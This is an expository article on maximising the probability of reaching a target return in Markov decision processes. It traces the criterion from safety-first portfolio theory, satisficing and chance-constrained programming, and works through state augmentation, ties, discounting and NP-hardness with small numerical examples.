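# Maximising the probability of reaching a target in sequential decision making

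## What a target criterion is and where it came from

A target criterion ranks plans of action by how likely they are to bring the total reward up to a set level. The more common criterion ranks them by the total reward they bring on average. The two can favour different plans when outcomes are uncertain. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a driver who must choose a route to the airport soon before her flight, when the travel time on each stretch of road is random. Her average travel time matters much less than whether she catches the plane. Xu and Mannor see the same structure in finance, where discrete events trigger some derivatives, and in aircraft design, where engineers look for the reconfiguration policy with the best chance of avoiding a critical failure.

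### The decision problem

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and probabilities for the next state and the reward. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. On the drive, the state is the junction the driver has reached, the action is the road she takes next, and the reward is minus the number of minutes that road takes.

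A policy is a rule that says which action to take. It may depend on the current state alone or on the whole history so far, and it may involve the toss of a coin. The return, G, is the total reward of one run:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at each step, and γ ≤ 1 is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards when it is below 1. For the drive, γ is 1 and G is minus the total driving time.

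Because the roads are random, each policy produces a probability distribution over returns, so choosing between policies requires a way to compare distributions. The usual way is to compare expected returns, where the expected return E[G] is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. White (1988) surveyed the alternatives in *Mean, Variance, and Probabilistic Criteria in Finite Markov Decision Processes*, found that the vast majority of work on MDPs used expected or long-run average return, and warned that this "may be quite insufficient to characterize the problem" as the decision maker sees it. Someone who maximises E[G] is in effect risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a sure amount and a gamble with the same average.

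Suppose that the gate closes in 60 minutes and that the driver has three routes.

| Route | Driving time | Average time | Chance of arriving within 60 minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 35 minutes (80%) or 80 minutes (20%) | 44 minutes | 80% | €3 |
| Toll road | always 46 minutes | 46 minutes | 100% | €12 |
| Back roads | always 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 100% | €4 |

The motorway has the shortest average time, 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 80 = 44 minutes, but it is also the only route on which she can miss the plane.

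### Three ways to use a target

The target τ is the level that the return should reach, and α is a required probability of success. For the drive, τ is −60. The literature uses these two numbers in three ways.

- Maximise P(G ≥ τ), the threshold probability: the decision maker fixes the level and looks for the policy most likely to reach it.
- Maximise the level that the return reaches with probability at least α, which is a quantile of the return: the decision maker fixes the probability and looks for the highest level that a policy can secure with it.
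- Require P(G ≥ τ) ≥ α, a chance constraint, and optimise something else: the decision maker fixes both numbers and uses whatever freedom is left to save money, say, or to raise the average return.

These criteria give different answers for the routes in the table. The toll road and the back roads tie on threshold probability, since both are certain to get the driver there in time and the four-minute difference between them doesn't affect that probability. If she wants the earliest arrival time she can secure with 90% probability, she takes the toll road, at 46 minutes compared with 80 for the motorway. If she requires a 95% chance of catching the plane and otherwise wants to spend as little as possible, she takes the back roads.

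A target criterion does not always favour caution. If the gate closes in 40 minutes instead, the motorway gives the driver an 80% chance of arriving in time and the other two routes give her none, so maximising her threshold probability means taking the most variable route. Lowering α has a similar effect. At 75%, the motorway meets a 35-minute target with the required probability, and it also becomes the cheapest route that satisfies the chance constraint for a 60-minute deadline.

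Definitions differ on whether a return exactly equal to the target τ counts as a success. The choice makes no difference when the return has a continuous distribution, but it can change which policy is best when the return can equal τ with positive probability, as can happen with whole-number rewards.

The table also leaves out the sequential part of the problem, since it treats each route as a single choice, while a real driver can turn off at the next junction. If she wants the lowest average time, she needs to know only where she is, because nothing she does next can recover the minutes already lost, but to catch the plane she must also know how much time is left. The standard methods therefore add to the state whatever remains of the target.

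### Safety first

The idea entered portfolio theory in 1952, when A. D. Roy proposed his "safety first" rule for investors. In *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) describe the rule as choosing the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster, meaning final wealth below a chosen level. The portfolio must fit the budget, and its expected final wealth must be at least the disaster level.

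If a portfolio's return is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that it falls below the disaster level d is Φ((d − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Because Φ is increasing, the investor minimises this probability by choosing the portfolio with the largest (μ − d)/σ. In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) adapts the rule to returns that are not normal and notes that in the normal case it reduces to maximising the Sharpe ratio, which measures return in excess of a benchmark per unit of risk.

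Suppose one asset returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and another returns 4% with a standard deviation of 4. Against a disaster level of −2%, their ratios are 0.8 and 1.5, which correspond to disaster probabilities of about 21% and 7%, so safety first selects the asset with the lower average. If the level is 8% instead, the ratios are −0.2 and −1, the probabilities of falling short are about 58% and 84%, and the same rule would select the riskier asset. Roy's condition on expected wealth excludes this case, because neither asset is expected to return 8%. Xu and Mannor's definition has no such condition, so their target can be any real number, including one far above what the agent can expect to earn.

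### Aspiration levels

Herbert Simon arrived at targets by considering the limits of human calculation. The classical theory of choice requires a person to attach a payoff to every possible outcome, to rank all the payoffs consistently and, in its probabilistic version, to know how likely each outcome is. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) found no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity. He proposed a payoff with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by an aspiration level. For example, a man selling a house may regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory.

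Simon considered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next and never gets to compare the two prices. Another was that the two-valued payoff may be a fair approximation to a finer one when extra money adds less and less satisfaction.

Simon's decision rule is to find a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then look for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set. This can take far less work than full evaluation. Simon tried it on two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ variations, and found that he needed to examine fewer than 100. A suitable action may not exist. The aspiration level tends to fall when the search keeps failing and to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find.

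This behaviour became known as "satisficing", Simon's term. Like maximising P(G ≥ τ), it distinguishes outcomes only by whether they reach a threshold. But Simon's rule does not use probabilities. He wanted an action that is sure to be good enough, which a person can check for with a rough list of possible outcomes. Maximising a threshold probability requires knowing how likely each outcome is. The payoff is simpler than the classical theory assumes, but the method still requires much of the calculation that Simon wanted to spare people.

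### Heating oil and the chance constraint

The chance constraint came from work on scheduling heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) did this work for Standard Oil of New Jersey and described it in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. According to a later account by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, the team first modelled the problem as a game against nature and looked for the schedule that did best in the worst case, but this treated the weather as a malevolent opponent who could see the company's plans. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but in some winters demand could exceed what it was able to supply, as had already happened several times. The team therefore wanted to express a policy that holds almost always, and settled on a condition that must hold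 with at least a stated probability.

Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, turned this into a general method for planning over time. They first determine the best probability distributions and then approximate them as closely as possible with decision rules of a prescribed form. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) distinguished three objectives a planner might pursue subject to such constraints: the highest expected value (the E model), the lowest variance (the V model) and the highest probability of reaching a given level (the P model). They offered the P model as a way to study Simon's satisficing alongside the more traditional objectives.

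In *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Kirby (1965) explained the motive for the P model. An E model can select a plan with a very high expected value but a very small chance of attaining it, while the P model selects a plan with a lower expected value and a good chance of attaining it. They wrote that people and firms often prefer the second kind of gamble, and that the P model was meant to help analyse that preference.

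### From planning to Markov decision processes

White's survey describes Charnes and Cooper's earlier work as single-period optimisation. This slightly understates the line of research, since Charnes and Kirby's problem has n periods and each decision can depend on what has happened so far. In an MDP, the current action can also change the probabilities of what happens next, whereas in their model no decision can alter the joint distribution of the random quantities, such as demand.

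The move to MDPs also made the mathematics less convenient. With expected returns, an optimal policy need not depend on the history, and the part of it that remains partway through a run is optimal for the rest of the run. White warned that either or both of these properties can fail under criteria based on variance or probability, and noted that some researchers had responded by adding the reward accumulated so far to the state.

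White (1993), in *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes*, treated the target criterion directly, for the total discounted reward in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. The threshold probability is the probability of falling short, so minimising it maximises the probability of exceeding the level. White derived an equation that the best achievable probability must satisfy and proved that there is an optimal stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step. He also adapted the two standard algorithms for MDPs, value iteration and policy iteration. Bouakiz and Kebir (1995), in *Target-level criterion in Markov decision processes*, studied the same criterion. They showed that the best achievable probability with an infinite horizon is the largest solution of the corresponding equation, and how finite-horizon problems relate to the infinite-horizon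 one. They cite Simon and also Dubins and Savage's book *How to Gamble If You Must*, because the criterion has a second origin in the study of gambling, which has little to do with modest aspirations.

Later researchers did not always know of this work. Xu and Mannor wrote in 2011 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had investigated the criterion for finite-horizon or discounted MDPs. The criterion has also had different names. *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, 2014) uses "risk-sensitive MDP", a term from a 1998 paper by Yu, Lin and Yan, for the problem of maximising the probability that total cost stays within a threshold. With costs written as negative rewards, this is the same criterion, P(G ≥ τ).

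### Less of a maximiser, or a maximiser of something else?

Charnes and Cooper's use of the P model to study satisficing raises a question that recurs throughout the subject. Does an agent with a target maximise less, or does it maximise a different quantity just as fully?

There is a case for the first answer. Charnes and Kirby observed that in a P model "we gain nothing" by pushing the total above the target, and that such problems therefore tend to have many optimal solutions. But whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1, the planner still tries to raise it as far as possible. If the driver cares only about P(G ≥ τ) and has a 97% chance of catching her plane, she should pay any toll that raises it to 98%. Simon's house seller, by contrast, takes the first offer that meets his price.

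Even the seller is a less clear case than he seems. In an appendix, Simon worked out how a seller who knows the distribution of future offers should set his acceptance price to maximise the expected sale price. Each day's acceptance price should equal what he can expect to receive if he does not sell that day and sets later prices optimally. Suppose that one offer of $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000 arrives each day, all equally likely, and that he must sell by the third day. On the third day he accepts any offer, which yields $15,000 on average. His acceptance price is therefore $15,000 on the second day, and on the first it is the average of $20,000, $15,000 and $15,000, or about $16,700. An onlooker would see a man who stops as soon as he reaches a moderate target, even though he is maximising expected money throughout.

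Maximising the probability of reaching a target is a special case of maximising expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. If an outcome has utility 1 when G ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is exactly P(G ≥ τ). Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* that someone who maximises expected utility cannot in general also be maximising the probability of a gain, while Xu and Mannor cite 1996 work by Castagnoli and LiCalzi as a justification of the target criterion from the axioms of decision theory. They can both be right, because Samuelson's "in general" allows for exceptions such as this one.

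## Adding the remaining target to the state

To catch her plane, the driver had to know how much time she had left as well as where she was. Xu and Mannor use a two-step problem to show how much an agent can lose by looking only at the current state.

### A two-step example

The agent starts in state s₀, where its only action gives a reward of +1 or −1, each with probability 0.5, and always leads to state s₁. In s₁ the agent chooses between action a, which always gives 0, and action b, which gives +1 or −2, each with probability 0.5. The run then ends. Rewards are not discounted, and the target is 0.

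The agent can react to the first reward in four ways.

| Choice in s₁ | Possible returns | P(G ≥ 0) | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | +1 (50%), −1 (50%) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always b | +2, 0, −1, −3 (25% each) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| a after +1, b after −1 | +1 (50%), 0 (25%), −3 (25%) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| b after +1, a after −1 | +2 (25%), −1 (75%) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

An agent that sees only that it is in s₁ must act the same way after a gain as after a loss, so it reaches the target half the time. Choosing randomly between a and b does not change this. If the agent picks a with probability q, it succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)/2 after a gain and (1 − q)/2 after a loss, and these average 0.5 for every q.

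An agent that remembers the first reward does better. After +1 it already has enough, and action a keeps it there. After −1 it needs a reward of +1, which only action b can give. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This policy has a mean return of −0.25, compared with 0 for always choosing a, so an agent that maximised expected return would reject it. The mean is a poor guide to the chance of success here, since the opposite policy in the last row has the same mean but succeeds only a quarter of the time.

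### Working backwards

Let x be the remaining target, meaning τ minus the rewards earned so far. The pair (s, x) is the augmented state. Let Vₜ(s, x) be the highest probability with which an agent in state s at step t can still earn at least x. If T is the last step, then after it

V_{T+1}(s, x) = 1 if x ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

At every earlier step,

Vₜ(s, x) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′, x − r),

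where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and rewards r, and p is their probability. For each action, the agent averages its chances of success over what might happen next, with the remaining target reduced by the reward, and it takes the action with the highest average.

In the two-step example, the calculation starts in s₁.

| Remaining target in s₁ | Chance with a | Chance with b | Best action |
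|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −2 | 1 | 1 | either |
| −2 < x ≤ 0 | 1 | 0.5 | a |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | 0 | 0.5 | b |
| x > 1 | 0 | 0 | either |

From s₀ with target 0, the agent arrives in s₁ with a remaining target of −1 or 1, so V₁(s₀, 0) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, as before.

The same table also gives the solution for every other target. The best achievable probability is 1 for targets up to −1, 0.75 up to 0, 0.5 up to 1, 0.25 up to 2, and 0 beyond that. The best policy also depends on the target. For a target of −1 the agent should always choose a, while for a target of 2 it must choose b after a gain. Xu and Mannor found the same dependence in a simulated maintenance problem with 20 periods. In each period the operator either replaces a machine at a random cost or leaves it to wear out further at no cost. They computed a separate policy for each of five cost limits, and each had the best chance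 of staying within its own limit.

Xu and Mannor record the accumulated reward C instead of the remaining target x, which is equivalent because x = τ − C. They build a new MDP whose states are pairs (s, C) and whose only reward is 1, received at the end if C ≥ τ. The expected return in this MDP equals the probability of success in the original, so the standard methods for expected returns apply. However, the new MDP has many more states, and their number determines the running time.

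### Why coins and longer memories do not help

An agent that randomises could make all its random choices before the run starts and then follow the resulting deterministic policy. Its overall chance of success is therefore an average of the deterministic policies' chances, weighted by the probability of selecting each policy, and cannot exceed the highest of them. In the two-step example, no weighted average of 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 exceeds 0.75. This argument depends on the agent having a single quantity to maximise. Xu and Mannor note that randomising may be necessary when the agent maximises expected reward subject to a required probability of success.

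Remembering more of the history does not help either. Suppose two histories lead to the same state at the same step with the same remaining target. The future rewards depend only on the state and on what the agent does next, and the agent needs the same amount from them in both cases, so every way of continuing has the same chance of success after either history. If a policy continues differently after the two histories, one continuation is at least as good as the other, and the agent can use it in both cases. Deterministic policies that depend only on the step, the state and the remaining target are therefore sufficient.

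### Keeping to the plan

An agent is time-consistent if the plan it considers best at the start is still best at every later point the plan leads to, judged by the criterion the agent uses at that point. An agent that maximises expected return is automatically time-consistent. If it instead maximises the probability of reaching a target, its time consistency depends on what it keeps track of as it acts.

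An agent that carries the remaining target keeps to its original plan. After a first reward of −1, it needs +1 from the last step, so it chooses b. If the agent instead adopts a fresh target of 0 on arriving in s₁ and counts only the reward still to come, it always chooses a, because a meets that target for certain and b does so only half the time. Its chance of finishing with G ≥ 0 then falls from 0.75 to 0.5, even though it maximises a probability of success at each step.

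The driver on her way to the airport would make this mistake if she gave herself a new 60 minutes at every junction. Osogami and Morimura describe a related difficulty in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*. Under some risk-sensitive criteria, the best policy depends on the state where the run begins. An agent that begins in s₁ with a target of 0 should choose a, while an agent with the same target that reaches s₁ after losing 1 should choose b. If the state includes the remaining target, one rule covers both agents, because the first is in (s₁, 0) and the second is in (s₁, 1).

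### When the target is safe or out of reach

In the first and last rows of the table for s₁, both actions are equally good. If the original target is −1 and the first reward is +1, the remaining target is −2. Even the worst result of action b meets this target, so the agent has no reason to prefer a under this criterion, although b loses 0.5 on average. If the original target is 1 and the first reward is −1, the remaining target is 2, which neither action can reach. The agent is then indifferent between finishing at −1 and risking −3.

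In these cases, the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. The simplest remedy is to choose, among the actions with the highest chance of success, the one with the highest expected return. This doesn't reduce the chance of success. *Target Value Criterion in Markov Decision Processes* (Moritz, 2014) considers a weighted combination of the expected total and a penalty for missing the target. This also removes the indifference, but the agent can then accept a lower chance of success for a higher average.

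Being slightly short of a safe position can change which action the agent prefers. In s₁, it strictly prefers a when the remaining target is 0, but when the remaining target is 1 it strictly prefers b, which is riskier and has a lower mean. This is a small example of gambling when behind.

### Discounted returns and boundary conditions

With a discount factor γ below 1, the return is G = r₁ + γG′, where G′ is the discounted return from the second step onwards. The agent therefore reaches the target τ exactly when G′ ≥ (τ − r₁)/γ, so after a step with reward r, the remaining target changes from x to (x − r)/γ. Dividing by γ compensates for the discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and the remaining target is 10, a reward of 1 leaves it at 9/0.9 = 10. A reward of 2 lowers it to about 8.9, and a reward of 0 raises it to about 11.1.

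For a run without end, the recursion becomes

V(s, x) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) V(s′, (x − r)/γ).

The equation no longer includes the step number, because the agent always has infinitely many steps left and x already allows for the discounting so far. But there is also no last step at which to check whether x ≤ 0, and without that check the equation has many false solutions. Any constant V satisfies it. For example, if V equals 0.37 everywhere, the average on the right-hand side is 0.37 for every action, so the maximum is also 0.37 and the equation holds.

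If every reward lies between 0 and H, the return lies between 0 and H/(1 − γ), so V must be 1 when x is negative and 0 when x is above H/(1 − γ). No constant satisfies both boundary conditions. Toyonaga and Nakao (2000), in *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, impose these conditions and restate a result of White's that leads to the right solution. They work with the probability of failure. In terms of the probability of success, the procedure starts from a function that is 1 for x < 0 and 0 otherwise, as if the agent earned nothing more. Applying the recursion n times gives the best achievable probability for a run of n steps, which converges to the best achievable probability for the infinite run as n grows.

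Toyonaga and Nakao also start from the opposite assumption, that every later reward will be H. The resulting function is 1 when x is at most H/(1 − γ). Applying the recursion now lowers the function, and the true curve always lies between the two approximations. In an example with three states, three actions and γ = 0.05, the two approximations for one of the states were within 0.003 of each other after eight rounds, when each curve had 10,857 jumps.

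The two procedures can have different limits. Starting from no further reward leads to the best probability of exceeding the target, P(G > τ), while starting from the highest rewards leads to the best probability of at least reaching it, P(G ≥ τ). Both limits satisfy the recursion and the boundary conditions, and they differ only at targets where the best probability jumps. Any other solution that satisfies the boundary conditions lies between them. This helps to explain why Bouakiz and Kebir could characterise the best achievable probability as the largest solution, which is correct if a tie counts as success. "Largest" here means largest among solutions that satisfy the boundary conditions, since the constant 1 also solves the recursion.

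### Ties and the existence of an optimal policy

White's equation has held up better than the accompanying proofs. In *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes*, White claimed that an optimal stationary policy exists. But in *Optimal policy for minimizing risk models in Markov decision processes*, Ohtsubo and Toyonaga report that one of White's lemmas is incorrect, as Wu and Lin had pointed out in 1999. Ohtsubo and Toyonaga give a condition under which the lemma holds and show that an optimal policy then exists.

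When a tie counts as failure, an agent can follow the recursion and still fail. For example, an agent may want a return strictly above 0 in a state where it has two options. It can wait, which gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing, or place a single bet, which gives +1 or −1 with equal probability and ends the run. The best achievable probability of success is 0.5, by betting. Waiting one step leaves the remaining target at 0 and the best achievable probability at 0.5, so waiting also attains the maximum in the recursion. The agent can therefore choose to wait at every step, in which case it never succeeds.

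This cannot happen when a tie counts as success. An agent that always picks a maximising action then keeps the target within reach forever with at least the best achievable probability. If the return fell short of the target by any amount, repeated division by γ would eventually push the remaining target above H/(1 − γ), which is out of reach. So if the target stays within reach forever, the agent has met it.

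The difference between P(G > τ) and P(G ≥ τ) also divides the wider family of threshold problems, in which an agent maximises or minimises the probability of ending above or below a level, with ties included or excluded. *Equivalence classes for optimizing risk models in Markov decision processes* considers eight such problems, sorts them into two equivalence classes and notes that earlier work, including White's, had treated only one. Taking complements and reversing the sign of the rewards turn problems within a class into one another, but neither operation changes whether a tie counts as success.

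### Random horizons and targets at every stage

Many projects have no fixed end date, yet do not go on forever. Moritz models this with a process that stops after each step with probability 1 − β. If each action in each state pays a fixed reward r and nothing further is paid at the end, the recursion is

V(s, x) = maxₐ { (1 − β) · 1[x − r ≤ 0] + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, (x − r)/γ) },

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The new term supplies the check that the endless run lacked. Constants no longer solve the equation, its solution is unique, and Moritz proves that an optimal stationary policy exists. He motivates the target criterion with a three-state example in which the process stops with probability 0.2 after each step. In 1,000 simulated runs, the policy with the highest expected total fell short of that expected total about 70% of the time, whichever state the run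 started in.

For expected returns, discounting by γ is equivalent to stopping with probability 1 − γ after each step. This equivalence does not hold for target probabilities, although Moritz argues that it does. If every step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.5, the discounted return can never exceed 2, so it cannot reach a target of 3. If the run instead stops with probability 0.5 after each step, without discounting the rewards, it reaches 3 with probability 0.25, the chance of lasting at least three steps. The two returns have the same mean but different distributions. Most of Moritz's later results assume no discounting, so the error mainly limits how far those results extend to discounted problems.

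A run can also end when the process first enters a particular set of states, such as when the driver reaches the airport. *Optimal threshold probability in undiscounted Markov decision processes with a target set* (2004) treats this case without discounting. The recursion again has a unique solution, and an optimal stationary policy also exists.

Some problems set a target for every stage, such as a firm that must keep enough cash on hand throughout the year. *Threshold probability of non-terminal type in finite horizon Markov decision processes* (2011) shows how to maximise the probability of meeting all the targets. Success can be written as a product with one factor for each stage, which is 1 if the target is met and 0 if it is missed, so a single missed target makes the product 0. If the two-step agent must have a total of at least 0 after each step, a first reward of −1 means failure,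 and its best probability of success falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

Researchers in this area call enlarging the state "invariant imbedding", and they use it for other criteria too. Ohtsubo cites Iwamoto and colleagues (2001), who study decision problems that score a run by its worst stage. They give an example in which no policy based on the original state alone is optimal, while an optimal policy based on the enlarged state always exists.

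### Criteria that need no larger state

An agent can optimise some criteria besides expected return without tracking what it has earned. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies these criteria for problems with a finite horizon and no discounting. It considers a planner that works backwards from the last step, calculating the probability distribution of future reward for each action in each state and keeping the action whose distribution scores highest on the criterion. This method finds the best policy in every MDP only if the criterion has two properties.

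- Independence: if distribution P scores higher than Q, it still does so after the planner mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third distribution.
- Translation: if P scores higher than Q, adding the same constant to every outcome of both does not reverse the ranking.

The translation property is necessary because rewards already earned add a constant to every outcome. The probability of reaching a target satisfies independence, as any expected utility does, but it violates translation. In s₁ with target 0, action a succeeds with probability 1 and action b with probability 0.5. A first reward of −1 lowers every outcome by 1, so a then succeeds with probability 0 and b still with probability 0.5.

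Quantiles, by contrast, satisfy translation, because adding a constant to every outcome moves a quantile by that constant, but Marthe and colleagues note that quantiles violate independence. In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) therefore approach quantiles through a series of threshold-probability problems.

Among criteria that change continuously as the distribution changes, Marthe and colleagues prove that only the mean and the exponential utilities qualify, apart from criteria that rank distributions in the same way as one of these. An exponential utility has the form

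(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

where a positive λ favours risk and a negative λ avoids it. As λ approaches 0, the formula approaches the mean. It passes the translation test because exp(λ(c + G)) = exp(λc) × exp(λG), so rewards already earned multiply the term for every option by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. The probability of reaching a target is not continuous in this sense, since lowering a certain return from 0 to −0.001 reduces the chance of reaching 0 from 1 to 0. The theorem therefore does not cover it, but its violation of translation is enough to exclude it.

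No choice of λ raises the two-step agent's chance of reaching 0 above 0.5, because the agent ranks the two actions the same way after a gain as after a loss. With λ = 1, action b scores about 0.36 in s₁ and action a scores 0, so the agent always chooses b. With λ = −1, b scores about −1.36, so the agent always chooses a.

Marthe and colleagues' planner knows the full distribution of future rewards in every state, which many recent learning methods estimate. Knowing this distribution does not help here, because the missing information is about the past. Marthe and colleagues point out that adding the accumulated reward to the state avoids the restriction without contradicting their theorem, although the resulting algorithms need much more computation in practice. The restriction is tighter under discounting, where exponential utilities also fail unless the planner changes the utility function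 from one step to the next. The best rule then depends on the step too.

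## How hard the problem is to compute

The recursion on the augmented state solves any problem with a fixed number of steps and finitely many possible rewards, but the table it fills in can be enormous. A problem with a few dozen states can need billions of entries if the rewards are large numbers, whereas the two-step example needed only a handful. Computer scientists measure this growth against the length of the problem's description, which is the number of symbols needed to write down the states, actions, probabilities and rewards. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of operations never exceeds some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube.

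Expected discounted return can be maximised in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) restates the well-known result that the problem reduces to a linear program of polynomial size. Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, list two more cases: the expected total reward before the process reaches a target state, and the long-run average reward. These problems are easier because expectations add up over steps. The agent needs only one number per state, the best expected reward from there on, however large the rewards are.

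Very long horizons are an exception, because even expected return becomes hard to maximise. A horizon of a million steps takes only seven digits to write down, but the backward recursion needs a million rounds. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, proved that when the input gives the horizon in digits, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a given first action is optimal for expected return. For the rest of this comparison, the horizon is short enough to write out step by step. Maximising expected return is then easy, but maximising the probability of reaching a target is still hard.

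### The reduction from the knapsack problem

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

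Xu and Mannor prove that the target problem is NP-hard by using it to solve the knapsack problem, which is at least as hard as every problem in NP. In the knapsack problem, each item i has a value vᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the question is whether some selection of items has a total value of at least V and total weight of at most W.

In Xu and Mannor's construction, the agent comes to the items one at a time. If it leaves an item, it earns nothing and moves on. If it takes item i, it earns vᵢ and moves on safely with probability 2^(−wᵢ). Otherwise it enters a bad state and loses twice the combined value of all the items, which puts the target out of reach. The probability that the agent avoids the bad state is therefore 2 to the power of minus the total weight of the items it takes. This probability is at least 2^(−W) exactly when the total weight is at most W.

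Suppose there are three items, with values 2, 3 and 4 and weights 1, 2 and 3.

| Items taken | Total value | Total weight | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 1/32 |
| All three | 9 | 6 | 1/64 |

If the knapsack can hold a weight of 3 and must contain a value of 5, the agent's target is τ = 5 and its required success probability is α = 1/8. Taking items 1 and 2 reaches the target with the required probability, so the answer is yes. If the required value is 6, the best chance of reaching it is 1/16, so the answer is no. The number of possible selections grows from eight with three items to about 10¹⁵ with 50.

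As long as the agent survives, its own choices determine its total reward, so tracking the total gives it no advantage here. The hardness result therefore holds both for policies that remember past rewards and for policies that depend only on the step and the state.

The construction needs a repair because the new problem can be exponentially longer than the knapsack problem it came from. Written as a fraction, 2^(−w) takes about w binary digits, while the weight w takes only about log₂ w. Using only small weights would not help, because knapsack problems with small weights are easy. One solution is to let the agent survive item i with probability 1 − wᵢ/M and to set α = 1 − W/M, where M is the square of the combined weight of all the items. The survival probabilities are then so close to 1 that multiplying them has almost the same effect as adding the weights, and the error is too small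 to change the answer. In the example, M is 36 and α is 0.917. Items 1 and 2 together have a survival probability of 0.918, and items 1 and 3 have 0.891.

Without randomness, a target on a single reward is easy to handle, because the agent only has to find the highest total it can reach. The problem is hard again if rewards and costs are separate. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) considers an agent that maximises reward while keeping a discounted cost within a limit with a required probability. If nothing is random, a policy's probability of staying within the limit is either 0 or 1, so the limit acts as the capacity of a knapsack, and finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

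### Whole-number rewards

Computers can still solve many practical cases even though the problem is NP-hard. Suppose every reward is a whole number between −K and K and the run has T steps. The total so far then lies between −TK and TK, so it has at most 2TK + 1 possible values. With |S| states, the table in Xu and Mannor's method covers at most (2TK + 1)|S| pairs of state and total.

With 100 states, 20 steps and rewards of up to €10 in either direction, there are 40,100 pairs. Writing the rewards in cents, to allow for amounts such as €9.99, raises this to about four million. Each reward is only two digits longer, but the table is about 100 times larger. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in the number of digits needed to write them. The standard algorithm for the knapsack problem is also pseudo-polynomial.

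### Rounding other rewards

If the rewards are not whole numbers, Xu and Mannor round each one down to a multiple of δ = ε/T, where ε is an error the user chooses. In units of δ, the rewards are whole numbers of at most about KT/ε, so the table has roughly 2T²K/ε totals per state. Halving ε doubles the table's size. If ε is a fixed fraction of K, such as 1%, the size no longer depends on K.

Rounding down lowers each reward by less than δ and the return by less than Tδ = ε. A run that earns at least τ + ε therefore still earns at least τ after rounding, and a run that earns at least τ after rounding also did so before. If π̂ is the best policy for the rounded problem, it follows that for every policy π

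P_π(G ≥ τ + ε) ≤ P_π̂(G ≥ τ).

The computed policy is at least as likely to reach the target as any policy is to reach a slightly higher target, but its chance of success is not necessarily close to the best possible. In the two-step example, the best chance is 0.75 for a target of 0 but only 0.5 for any target slightly above 0. With ε = 0.14, the grid size δ is 0.07, so a reward of +1 becomes 0.98 and a reward of −1 becomes −1.05. After a first reward of −1, success is impossible in the rounded problem, since −1.05 + 0.98 is below 0. Both actions then look equally good, and if the algorithm picks the safe one, the true chance of success is 0.5. Making the grid 100 times finer gives the same result, because 1 is still not a multiple of δ and the rounded total is still slightly below 0.

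A user who can accept a return slightly below the target can avoid this loss by giving the algorithm a target of τ − ε. The computed policy then reaches τ − ε at least as often as any policy reaches τ. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar relaxation for an agent whose accumulated cost may never exceed a budget B. Finding a near-optimal policy within this budget is NP-hard in general, so the method rounds costs in the agent's favour. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within the budget, but its costs may reach B + ε.

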